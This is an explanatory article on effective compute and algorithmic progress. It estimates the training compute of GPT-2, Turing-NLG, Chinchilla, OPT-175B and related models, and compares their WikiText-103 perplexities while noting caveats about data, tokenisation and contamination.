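# Effective-compute comparisons of language models from GPT-2 to Chinchilla

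## Effective compute and the models it is used to compare

Effective compute measures how much training an artificial intelligence model has had, combining the amount of computing used with how efficiently the training methods turned it into performance. Researchers use it to compare models from different years. Because methods improved, a training run in 2022 generally produced a better model than a run with the same number of calculations in 2014, and a count of calculations alone misses that difference. In 2020 OpenAI, which produced some of the first estimates, likened the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, although the change is in the opposite direction, since a dollar buys less over time and a unit of compute produces better performance.

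### What training a language model involves

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes a large amount of real text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

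The usual score for such a model is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

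Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication, whereas FLOP/s measures speed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the physical compute C of a training run, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

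The same work made scaling laws a standard tool. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, tokens or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly but slowly as each of these grows. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time are not limiting factors. Their fitted exponent for optimally allocated compute is 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

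Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If a new method lowers the loss by 5 percent without extra compute, the older method would need nearly three times the compute to match it. A small error in measuring the loss therefore produces a large error in the estimated compute.

A later formula splits the loss into parts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote it as

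L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

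Suppose an older training method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a newer one reaches the same loss with half of that. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. A run of 10^21 FLOP with the newer method then has an effective compute of 2 × 10^21 FLOP. In general:

effective compute = physical compute × compute-equivalent gain

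An effective-compute figure always depends on a reference method or date, much as a figure in "constant 2014 dollars" depends on 2014. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute in notable training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and that better methods contribute a further factor of about 3. Multiplying the two, it concludes that effective compute grows by a factor of more than 10 a year. It also estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and one million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a model about four years older.

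The halving example assumes that a gain measured at one size of training run also holds for a run whose old-method equivalent is twice as large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption by making the gain a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A single multiplier describes the improvement if f(C) is 2 everywhere. If f(C) is 2 for small runs and 10 for large ones, the gain is scale-dependent, and any single multiplier holds only for the size at which it was measured.

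Measuring a gain directly requires training models with and without the improvement, which is expensive, so researchers often look for published comparisons instead. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a way to do this for enhancements added after the main training. The analyst looks for a case in which a smaller model with the enhancement outperforms a larger model without it, ideally where the two are otherwise alike. The ratio of their training compute is an estimate of the gain, or at least a lower bound.

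### The four models

GPT-2, Turing-NLG, Chinchilla and OPT-175B are all transformers, a neural network design from 2017 that has dominated language modelling since.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta AI | May 2022 | 175 billion |

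GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, could answer questions, summarise and translate to a rudimentary degree, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released it in November 2019.

Turing-NLG was the largest language model published at the time. It was too large to fit on a single graphics processor, and Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* credits new software with spreading the work across many. Microsoft reported record scores on two standard language tests but offered only a private demonstration to a small group of academics.

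Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters rather than training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a large range of tasks.

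*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) introduced OPT-175B, which was meant to roughly match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model of the same size. Few outsiders could study models of this kind, so the team offered the trained parameters to researchers on request and published its code and a logbook of what went wrong during training.

All four models were surpassed long ago. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the top model on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The older models are still useful for effective-compute comparisons, partly because their developers published so much about them, whereas the training compute of newer models is often unknown.

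Parameter count is a poor measure of progress, even though it rises steadily with time in the table. Compute depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a smaller model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a larger one. Neither parameter count nor token count reflects the quality of the methods.

### Where the measure came from

Computer scientists have long judged sorting algorithms by the number of steps they need. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the same idea to neural networks by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much compute successive designs needed to reach it. The benchmark was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later designs on the same set of labelled images, ImageNet, and recorded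 when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy.

AlexNet was trained with 90 passes through the images, at about 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched AlexNet's performance after 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image. The compute needed had therefore fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

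The exact figure is a ratio between two training runs, so it depends heavily on how carefully people tuned each one. AlexNet was already within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown note that if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four. Neither point changes the conclusion that the gains were large.

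Hernandez and Brown also compared two translation models. Seq2Seq, from 2014, used an estimated 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The base version of the 2017 transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP over its full training run and matched Seq2Seq at English-to-French translation about 20 percent of the way through. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by 20 percent of 3.3 × 10^18 gives 61, so the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving roughly every six months. This decline is much faster than the one in image recognition, but the estimate comes from a single pair of models and an approximate reading of one training curve.

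"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" uses its image results to make an early estimate of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency on the AlexNet task improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The paper describes this step as more speculative than the rest of its work. The ​estimate applies a gain measured on modest image classifiers to giant runs that included game-playing systems. The paper suggests that 25 is probably too low for those runs, since progress in translation had been faster and the method gives no credit for the first system to do something new. AlexNet, for instance, is the starting point, so its own advance adds nothing to the measured gain.

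Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to relying on one fixed target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks slow, but they may need vastly more to reach a hard one, which makes nearly all the improvement seem to come from better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore collected published results for more than a hundred image classifiers, rather than retraining models, and fitted a single formula to all of them. The formula predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, its number of training images and its year of publication, which stands in for the quality of methods.

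The doubling time comes from comparing two fitted coefficients. One more year improved the compute side of the formula by 0.159, and a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute improved it by 0.154. A year of progress therefore had about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8, which corresponds to a doubling time of eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data and reported an average of about nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

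That interval easily contains the earlier figure of 16 months, so the two studies do not really conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet being an easy target, but their own numbers give this explanation little support. Their formula implies a halving time of 7.7 months for a target slightly below AlexNet's accuracy and 6.7 months for a considerably harder one. The halving time drops below a month only for targets close to the best accuracy of the day. The statistical approach can use many published models without rerunning them, but it has to assume a particular formula and a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their data were too limited to check whether the rate was constant.

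Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

### What the measure leaves out

In these studies, effective compute covers training a model but not running it afterwards. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they wanted to know which systems it was possible to build. Running costs can matter more to a company with many users, since it trains a model once but pays for every query. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same physical compute in training, but Chinchilla takes much less compute to run because it has a quarter of the parameters. Effective compute does not include that saving. It also leaves out failed experiments and trial runs, because researchers usually count only the final training run. Ho and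 colleagues also exclude improvements made after the main training, such as better ways of prompting a finished model.

The term "algorithmic progress", which refers to the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, is also a little misleading, because most estimates include the effect of better training data. In a February 2026 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who also led the language-model study, called the term something of a misnomer and suggested that better data may account for most of the gains. In an early example of such work on data, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated favourably, to get better text than an unfiltered web crawl would supply. If this kind of filtering lets a model reach a given loss with less compute, most estimates count the saving as algorithmic, even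 though the training algorithm is the same.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is even harder to fit into the definition of effective compute. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger BERT while using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold under the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

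## How much computing GPT-2, Turing-NLG, Chinchilla and OPT-175B used

Any error in the estimate of a model's physical compute causes a proportional error in its effective compute. Developers seldom publish the total compute (C), so analysts usually estimate it either from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), using the formula C ≈ 6ND, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When both kinds of information are available, analysts can check one estimate against the other.

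### Counting operations and counting chips

Two of the six operations per parameter and token are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, explains why the backward pass takes twice as many operations. It has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter in a layer, and also on each of the layer's inputs, because those inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Each of these calculations takes about two operations per parameter and token.

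The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention adds about 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the number of tokens in each training sequence, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and L is the number of layers. A transformer of the standard shape has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so leaving out attention lowers the estimate by a fraction of roughly S/(12d). That is about 5 percent for GPT-2, which has sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, and 1.4 percent for OPT-175B, which has sequences of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288.

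Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because their scaling laws were cleaner without it. This choice matters mainly for small models. The table holds about 38 million of the 124 million parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, but only about 80 million of the 1.5 billion in the largest.

D counts text again each time the model trains on it, because a second pass through the same text takes as many operations as the first. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database of AI models, therefore multiplies the dataset's size by the number of passes.

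The hardware method uses a different formula:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days of training, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. If utilisation was 30 percent, the training compute was 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

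Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation usually has to be guessed. Peak speed can also be ambiguous, since chips run several times faster when they use less precise numbers. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the precision, so a compute estimate could be off by a factor of four.

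### GPT-2

GPT-2 is the oldest of the four models, and its training compute is the hardest to estimate because OpenAI did not publish how many passes the model made through its training text or how long training took. OpenAI did publish the model's size and describe the text, a 40-gigabyte collection of web pages called WebText. At roughly four bytes per token, WebText contains about 10 billion tokens.

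The usual account of GPT-2's training hardware comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla in 2019. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy describes a run on 32 TPU v3 chips, Google's AI processors, for 168 hours. At $8 per chip per hour, the run cost about $43,000. *gpt2-xl*, the model's information sheet on the download site Hugging Face, lists the same number of chips and hours and attributes them to a Reddit post by one of GPT-2's authors. Karpathy's figures may well come from the same source, in which case they do not confirm the sheet.

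The word "chips" is probably a mistake. Synced (2019), citing a report in The Register, gave the hardware as 256 TPU v3 cores at $256 an hour. Google rented out TPUs as eight-core boards at $8 an hour per board, so 256 cores would be 32 boards and cost exactly $256 an hour. A commenter in *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, a discussion started by sharemywin, quotes someone with the same confusion, who first counted 256 rented units and then corrected the number to 32.

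A board held four chips, so the run probably used 128 chips. Google rated the TPU v3 at 420 trillion FLOP per second. This appears to be the speed of a whole board, according to a forum comment by bit_user in *Google Now Offering Pods With 1,000 Cloud TPUs to the Public*. At that speed, 32 boards would perform 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 168 hours. With utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, GPT-2's training compute would be between 2.4 × 10^21 and 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If OpenAI used 32 single chips instead, these figures would be a quarter as large.

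The number of training steps also gives a rough estimate of D. According to Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, OpenAI trained its GPT-2 models for 800,000 steps (parameter updates) with 512 sequences per step, but it gives no source for this. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, the total is 419 billion tokens, or about 42 passes through WebText. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, arrived at the same number of passes and called the figures shaky. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

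That is nearly twice what 32 single chips could have done in 168 hours at full speed. If both the step count and the training time are right, the machines must have been boards. Even then, utilisation would have been about 46 percent, which seems high for 2019. In the training run that Weights & Biases describes, the smallest GPT-2 took about 20 hours to complete 100,000 steps on 128 TPU v3 cores. If that run also used 512 sequences per step, its utilisation was only about 8 percent. OpenAI probably did much better, because larger models use chips more fully and it had more experience than one person with a week's access to the machines.

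A single pass through WebText would have needed only 9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1 percent of what the boards could do in a week. GPT-2's training almost certainly included many passes.

A reasonable central estimate for GPT-2 is 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with a range from 0.6 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^21. The bottom of the range corresponds to 8 percent utilisation on the boards, or 30 percent on 32 single chips. The top is the most the boards could physically have done. Even that is less than a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP that two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems had passed in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*.

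### Turing-NLG

For Turing-NLG, Microsoft published everything that the formula needs. Training ran for 300,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each:

D = 300,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 157 billion tokens

C ≈ 6 × 17 billion × 157 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

We can also check the parameter count from the model's 78 layers and width of 4,256, since 12 × 78 × 4,256² is 17.0 billion.

According to Microsoft's post, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was set to decline over 500,000 steps. Microsoft stopped training at 300,000, so anyone who took 500,000 steps to be the length of the run would overstate the compute by two-thirds.

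Microsoft did not publish the training time, so the hardware formula cannot give an independent estimate, but it can show whether 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP is plausible. Microsoft trained the model on V100s, and its new software could process 512 sequences per step on 256 of them, compared with the 1,024 V100s the older software needed. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, 256 V100s would have taken between 12 and 19 days to perform that many operations, which is plausible for a company of Microsoft's size.

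Microsoft took Turing-NLG's training settings from Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model with about 8 billion parameters, to make the two models comparable. If Megatron-LM was also trained for 300,000 steps, it used about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, half as much as Turing-NLG.

### Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 37 times the figure for Turing-NLG. Most of the increase came from training on more text, since Chinchilla has about four times as many parameters as Turing-NLG but processed about nine times as many tokens.

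Hoffmann and colleagues meant Chinchilla to use the same amount of compute as Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, Chinchilla used 17 percent more. This difference matters little for comparisons of performance, because with the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, 17 percent more compute would lower the loss by less than 1 percent.

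DeepMind trained Chinchilla on TPUs but did not publish how many it used or for how long, so the total can only be estimated from the formula. The missing hardware details matter much less than they do for GPT-2, because N and D are both known.

### OPT-175B

Meta published far more about the training of OPT-175B than the other developers did about theirs, and the two methods give different answers.

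The first difficulty with OPT-175B is the number of training tokens. Zhang and colleagues assembled a corpus of about 180 billion tokens, but their schedule lowered the learning rate over 300 billion, or about 1.7 passes through the corpus. The schedule alone does not prove that Meta processed 300 billion tokens, because a schedule can be longer than the run, as Turing-NLG's was. But 300 billion is the more likely number, because Meta was trying to match GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The hardware figures also suggest a number well above 180 billion.

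With 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. With 180 billion, it would give only 1.9 × 10^23.

Repeating some of the training text probably hurt OPT-175B's performance very little. Thomas trained two small GPT-2-style models on about 6.4 billion tokens each. One processed only new text, and the other processed the same 3.2 billion tokens twice. Their losses on text held back for testing were 3.325 and 3.326. These models were more than a thousand times smaller than OPT-175B, but the result suggests that it is reasonable to count repeated tokens the same as new ones.

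Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, the Nvidia chips that succeeded the V100. Each reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second, or 47 percent of its peak of 312 trillion. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* takes a total of 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP from Meta's records of the run. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's next family of language models, uses the same records to estimate that the run took 34 days on 992 A100s. At 147 trillion FLOP per second per chip, that comes to 4.28 × 10^23 FLOP. This match is weak confirmation, because both figures come from Meta's records and the 34 days may have been calculated by dividing the total by the speed.

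The total in Meta's records is 37 percent higher than the 6ND figure. One likely reason is recomputation. Chips do not have enough memory to keep every intermediate result of the forward pass until the backward pass needs it, so training software often discards most of them and calculates them again. This adds roughly a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. For OPT-175B, 8 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, within 3 percent of the recorded total. The recomputation explanation is only an inference from this arithmetic.

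Restarts could also explain part of the gap. After a failure, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and any training since then has to be repeated. Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. At the reported speed, 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would have taken 25 days instead of 34. Each restart would have had to waste about two hours of computing to account for all nine extra days. This is possible, but the close match with eight operations makes recomputation the better explanation for most of the gap.

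The same total also helps estimate the token count. If Meta had processed only 180 billion tokens, even eight operations per parameter per token would give just 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated work would then have to account for about 40 percent of the chips' total computation.

Hardware failures during the run forced the team to replace more than 100 machines over about two months. After a failure that needed manual attention, engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The loss also shot up at times, which is known as divergence, and the team usually responded by returning to an earlier copy and lowering the learning rate. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but switched back when the model soon stopped improving.

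According to Lockwood, OPT-175B's training run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, has put it at 56 days. Lockwood calculates that the chips were training the model for 52 to 59 percent of that time. A hardware estimate that multiplied 992 chips by the full calendar period would therefore be far too high, even if it used the correct chip speed.

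If physical compute means the operations actually performed, OPT-175B used 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6ND figure of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP is better for comparisons with the other models because it excludes recomputed operations. Recomputation saves memory but does not improve the model, and other developers may have recomputed as well without including it in their figures. Measured by 6ND, Chinchilla used 1.9 times as much compute as OPT-175B. Comparing Chinchilla's 6ND figure with Meta's recorded total would reduce the ratio to 1.4, but only because Meta's total includes recomputation.

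### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

GPT-3 and OPT-175B have the same number of parameters and processed about the same number of tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for both. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

In dollars, OPT-175B cost much less to train than GPT-3. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million (90 percent confidence interval $5 million to $33 million). OPT-175B's final run, two years later, cost an estimated $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, the estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 ($15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B ($4 million to $10 million).

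Better chips account for most of the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, and Meta trained OPT-175B on A100s. By 2022, the two chips cost about the same to rent. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100. The version Meta used also has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the V100, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Together, these advantages can make the A100 up to six times as efficient. Zhang and colleagues credit the newer chips and their own training software for OPT-175B's carbon footprint, which was one-seventh of GPT-3's.

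The central estimates imply that OPT-175B's final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's. Dividing the low end of GPT-3's interval by the high end of OPT-175B's gives a ratio of about 2, while dividing GPT-3's high end by OPT-175B's low end gives 22. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate for GPT-3. OPT-175B's cost is easier to check because *LLaMA* reports that the model took 809,472 chip-hours to train. A cost of $1.7 million works out to $2.10 per chip-hour.

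This saving does not add to OPT-175B's effective compute, because 10^23 FLOP counts the same at any price. Cheaper chips let a developer buy more operations with the same money.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the 6ND figure for each model except GPT-2, whose central estimate also accounts for the hardware. For the other six, the range runs from six to about eight operations per parameter per token, to allow for recomputation. Rounding and the omission of attention add a few percent.

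| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Unpublished, perhaps 420 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 0.6–8 × 10^21 |
| Megatron-LM | 8 billion | 157 billion, if it trained for 300,000 steps | 8 × 10^21 | 8–10 × 10^21 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 157 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.6–2.1 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.1–4.2 × 10^23 |
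| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.0–6.7 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9–7.8 × 10^23 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | Probably 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.1–4.3 × 10^23 |

On the central estimates, Chinchilla used about 200 times as much physical compute as GPT-2. The uncertainty in GPT-2's compute alone means this ratio could be anywhere from about 70 to nearly 1,000, which also affects any growth rate measured from GPT-2.

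## Comparing the models by how well they predict the same text

Compute figures measure how much training each model had, but not how well the training worked. To judge that, researchers need results from the same test for every model. The usual test for language models of this period was perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles in use since 2016.

### Why WikiText-103 became the standard

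WikiText-103 includes a training text and separate validation and test texts for scoring. Scoring by perplexity needs no human graders and works for any model that assigns probabilities to text, even if its developers didn't use the benchmark's training text.

Ho and colleagues chose perplexity partly because so many papers report it. Its simple relation to loss also let them build on existing scaling laws. They collected scores for about 410 models from 226 papers, measured on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 (a smaller version with the same test text) or Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text.

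Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss of a raw language model does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity therefore misses much of what went into the models of 2026. This does not affect comparisons among GPT-2, Turing-NLG, Chinchilla and OPT-175B, which had no such stage.

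### The published scores

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 reported a perplexity of 17.48 for the full model. Later in 2019, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues) reported 10.81 for its largest model, against a previous record of 15.79. Microsoft reported 10.21 for Turing-NLG. DeepMind's two models did better still. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported 8.12 for Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported 7.16 for Chinchilla.

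| Model | Perplexity | Loss | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.48 | 2.86 | 5.7% |
| Megatron-LM (8.3 billion parameters) | 10.81 | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| Turing-NLG | 10.21 | 2.32 | 9.8% |
| Gopher | 8.12 | 2.09 | 12.3% |
| Chinchilla | 7.16 | 1.97 | 14.0% |
| OPT-175B | No comparable score found | | |

The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so GPT-2's loss is ln 17.48 = 2.86 and Turing-NLG's is ln 10.21 = 2.32. With the exponent of 0.050 from the 2020 scaling laws, GPT-2's methods would have needed about 64 times the compute to reach Turing-NLG's loss. Turing-NLG used about five times as much compute as GPT-2, so the scores, taken at face value, imply that training methods became about twelve times as efficient in one year.

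Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG are a much better controlled pair, and they do not show the same pattern. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on the same type of data as Megatron-LM and with the same training settings. Turing-NLG's loss was 2.4 percent lower, which by the same exponent corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute, while Turing-NLG used about twice as much. The small shortfall may come from the learning-rate schedule. Both teams trained for 300,000 steps, but Microsoft's schedule was longer than its run, and Hoffmann and colleagues later found that models do best when the schedule and the run are about the same length.

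Rae and colleagues measured Gopher's perplexity as 8.12 on the benchmark's validation text, but Hoffmann and colleagues give it as 7.75 when they compare Gopher with Chinchilla. Rae and colleagues report 7.75 for a different collection of text, Curation Corpus, so the later figure may be a copying mistake. Based on the 0.050 exponent, Gopher would have needed about 3.5 times the compute to match Chinchilla if its perplexity was 8.12, but only about 2.2 times if it was 7.75.

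A comparable score for OPT-175B is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues reported its perplexity on two conversation benchmarks: 10.7 on the hidden test set of ConvAI2 and 9.7 on part of MultiSessionChat. The similarity between the ConvAI2 figure and Megatron-LM's 10.81 is a coincidence, because the two were measured on different text and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Megatron-LM had a perplexity of 9.27 on text held back from its own training data.

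*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) measured six OPT models, up to OPT-175B, on text held back from OPT's training data, including books, news and subtitles. The results are useful for comparing the OPT models with one another, but not with Chinchilla. The paper also settles OPT-175B's token count, which it gives as 300 billion.

Developers ran into the same difficulty in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and published some of OpenAI's figures (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. That is about half of Chinchilla's loss on WikiText-103, but source code is far more repetitive than an encyclopedia, so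 the difference does not mean that GPT-3.5 was that much better. Other developers cannot run their models on the same code because it is private.

### Wikipedia in the training data

Even on the same test text, scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The largest problem for GPT-2 is probably that OpenAI left Wikipedia out of its training data. Megatron-LM's training data included Wikipedia, although Shoeybi and colleagues removed the articles that appear in the WikiText-103 test set. Training on millions of other Wikipedia articles still gives a model a clear advantage at predicting a new one.

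The smallest Megatron-LM model, with 355 million parameters, scored 19.31. *Language acquisition* (2023) gives a score of 22 for the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lower scores are better, so Megatron-LM did better with less than half the parameters, even though the two models share the same basic design.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment from *The Pile* (2021) that suggests how large the effect can be. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. These scores can't be directly comparable with those in the table, since a model of that size would hardly beat Chinchilla. But the drop in loss, 0.39, is most of the gap between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. If Wikipedia had lowered GPT-2's loss by the same amount, the gap would have been 0.15.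 Three or four times as much compute would account for that, leaving none of the apparent twelvefold improvement in methods.

Better data normally counts as algorithmic progress, but training on text that resembles the test may do little for the model's performance on anything else. Both can lower perplexity, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

Using Wikipedia also creates a risk that the test text ends up in the training data. Shoeybi and colleagues found at most 10.8 percent of the test text's eight-word sequences in their training data. The benchmark's own training text contains 9.09 percent of the test sequences, so most of the matches are probably stock phrases. Rae and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents. Wikipedia was only 2 percent of Gopher's training mix, but that came to about 6 billion tokens, or one and a half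 passes through the 4-billion-token Wikipedia collection.

Hoffmann and colleagues warn that test text in the training data may have inflated Chinchilla's score, because Chinchilla trained on so much more data than Gopher. They therefore put more weight on other kinds of test. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on nearly all of those, so its lead is not in serious doubt, but the exact size of its lead in perplexity is uncertain.

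### Differences in how developers ran the test

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on what counts as a token. WikiText-103 comes divided into whole words, with a vocabulary of about 268,000. GPT-2 and Megatron-LM divide text into words and pieces of words, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, and Gopher's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. When a word is split into two pieces, the model makes two predictions, and the second is often easy. Averaging over pieces therefore produces a lower perplexity than averaging over words.

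Shoeybi and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the total error by 245,566, the number of tokens in the original version of the test text, instead of by the 270,329 pieces their software split it into. Without the correction, the same predictions would have given a loss of 2.38 × 245,566 / 270,329 = 2.16, or a perplexity of 8.7 instead of 10.81. That difference is much larger than the gap between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG.

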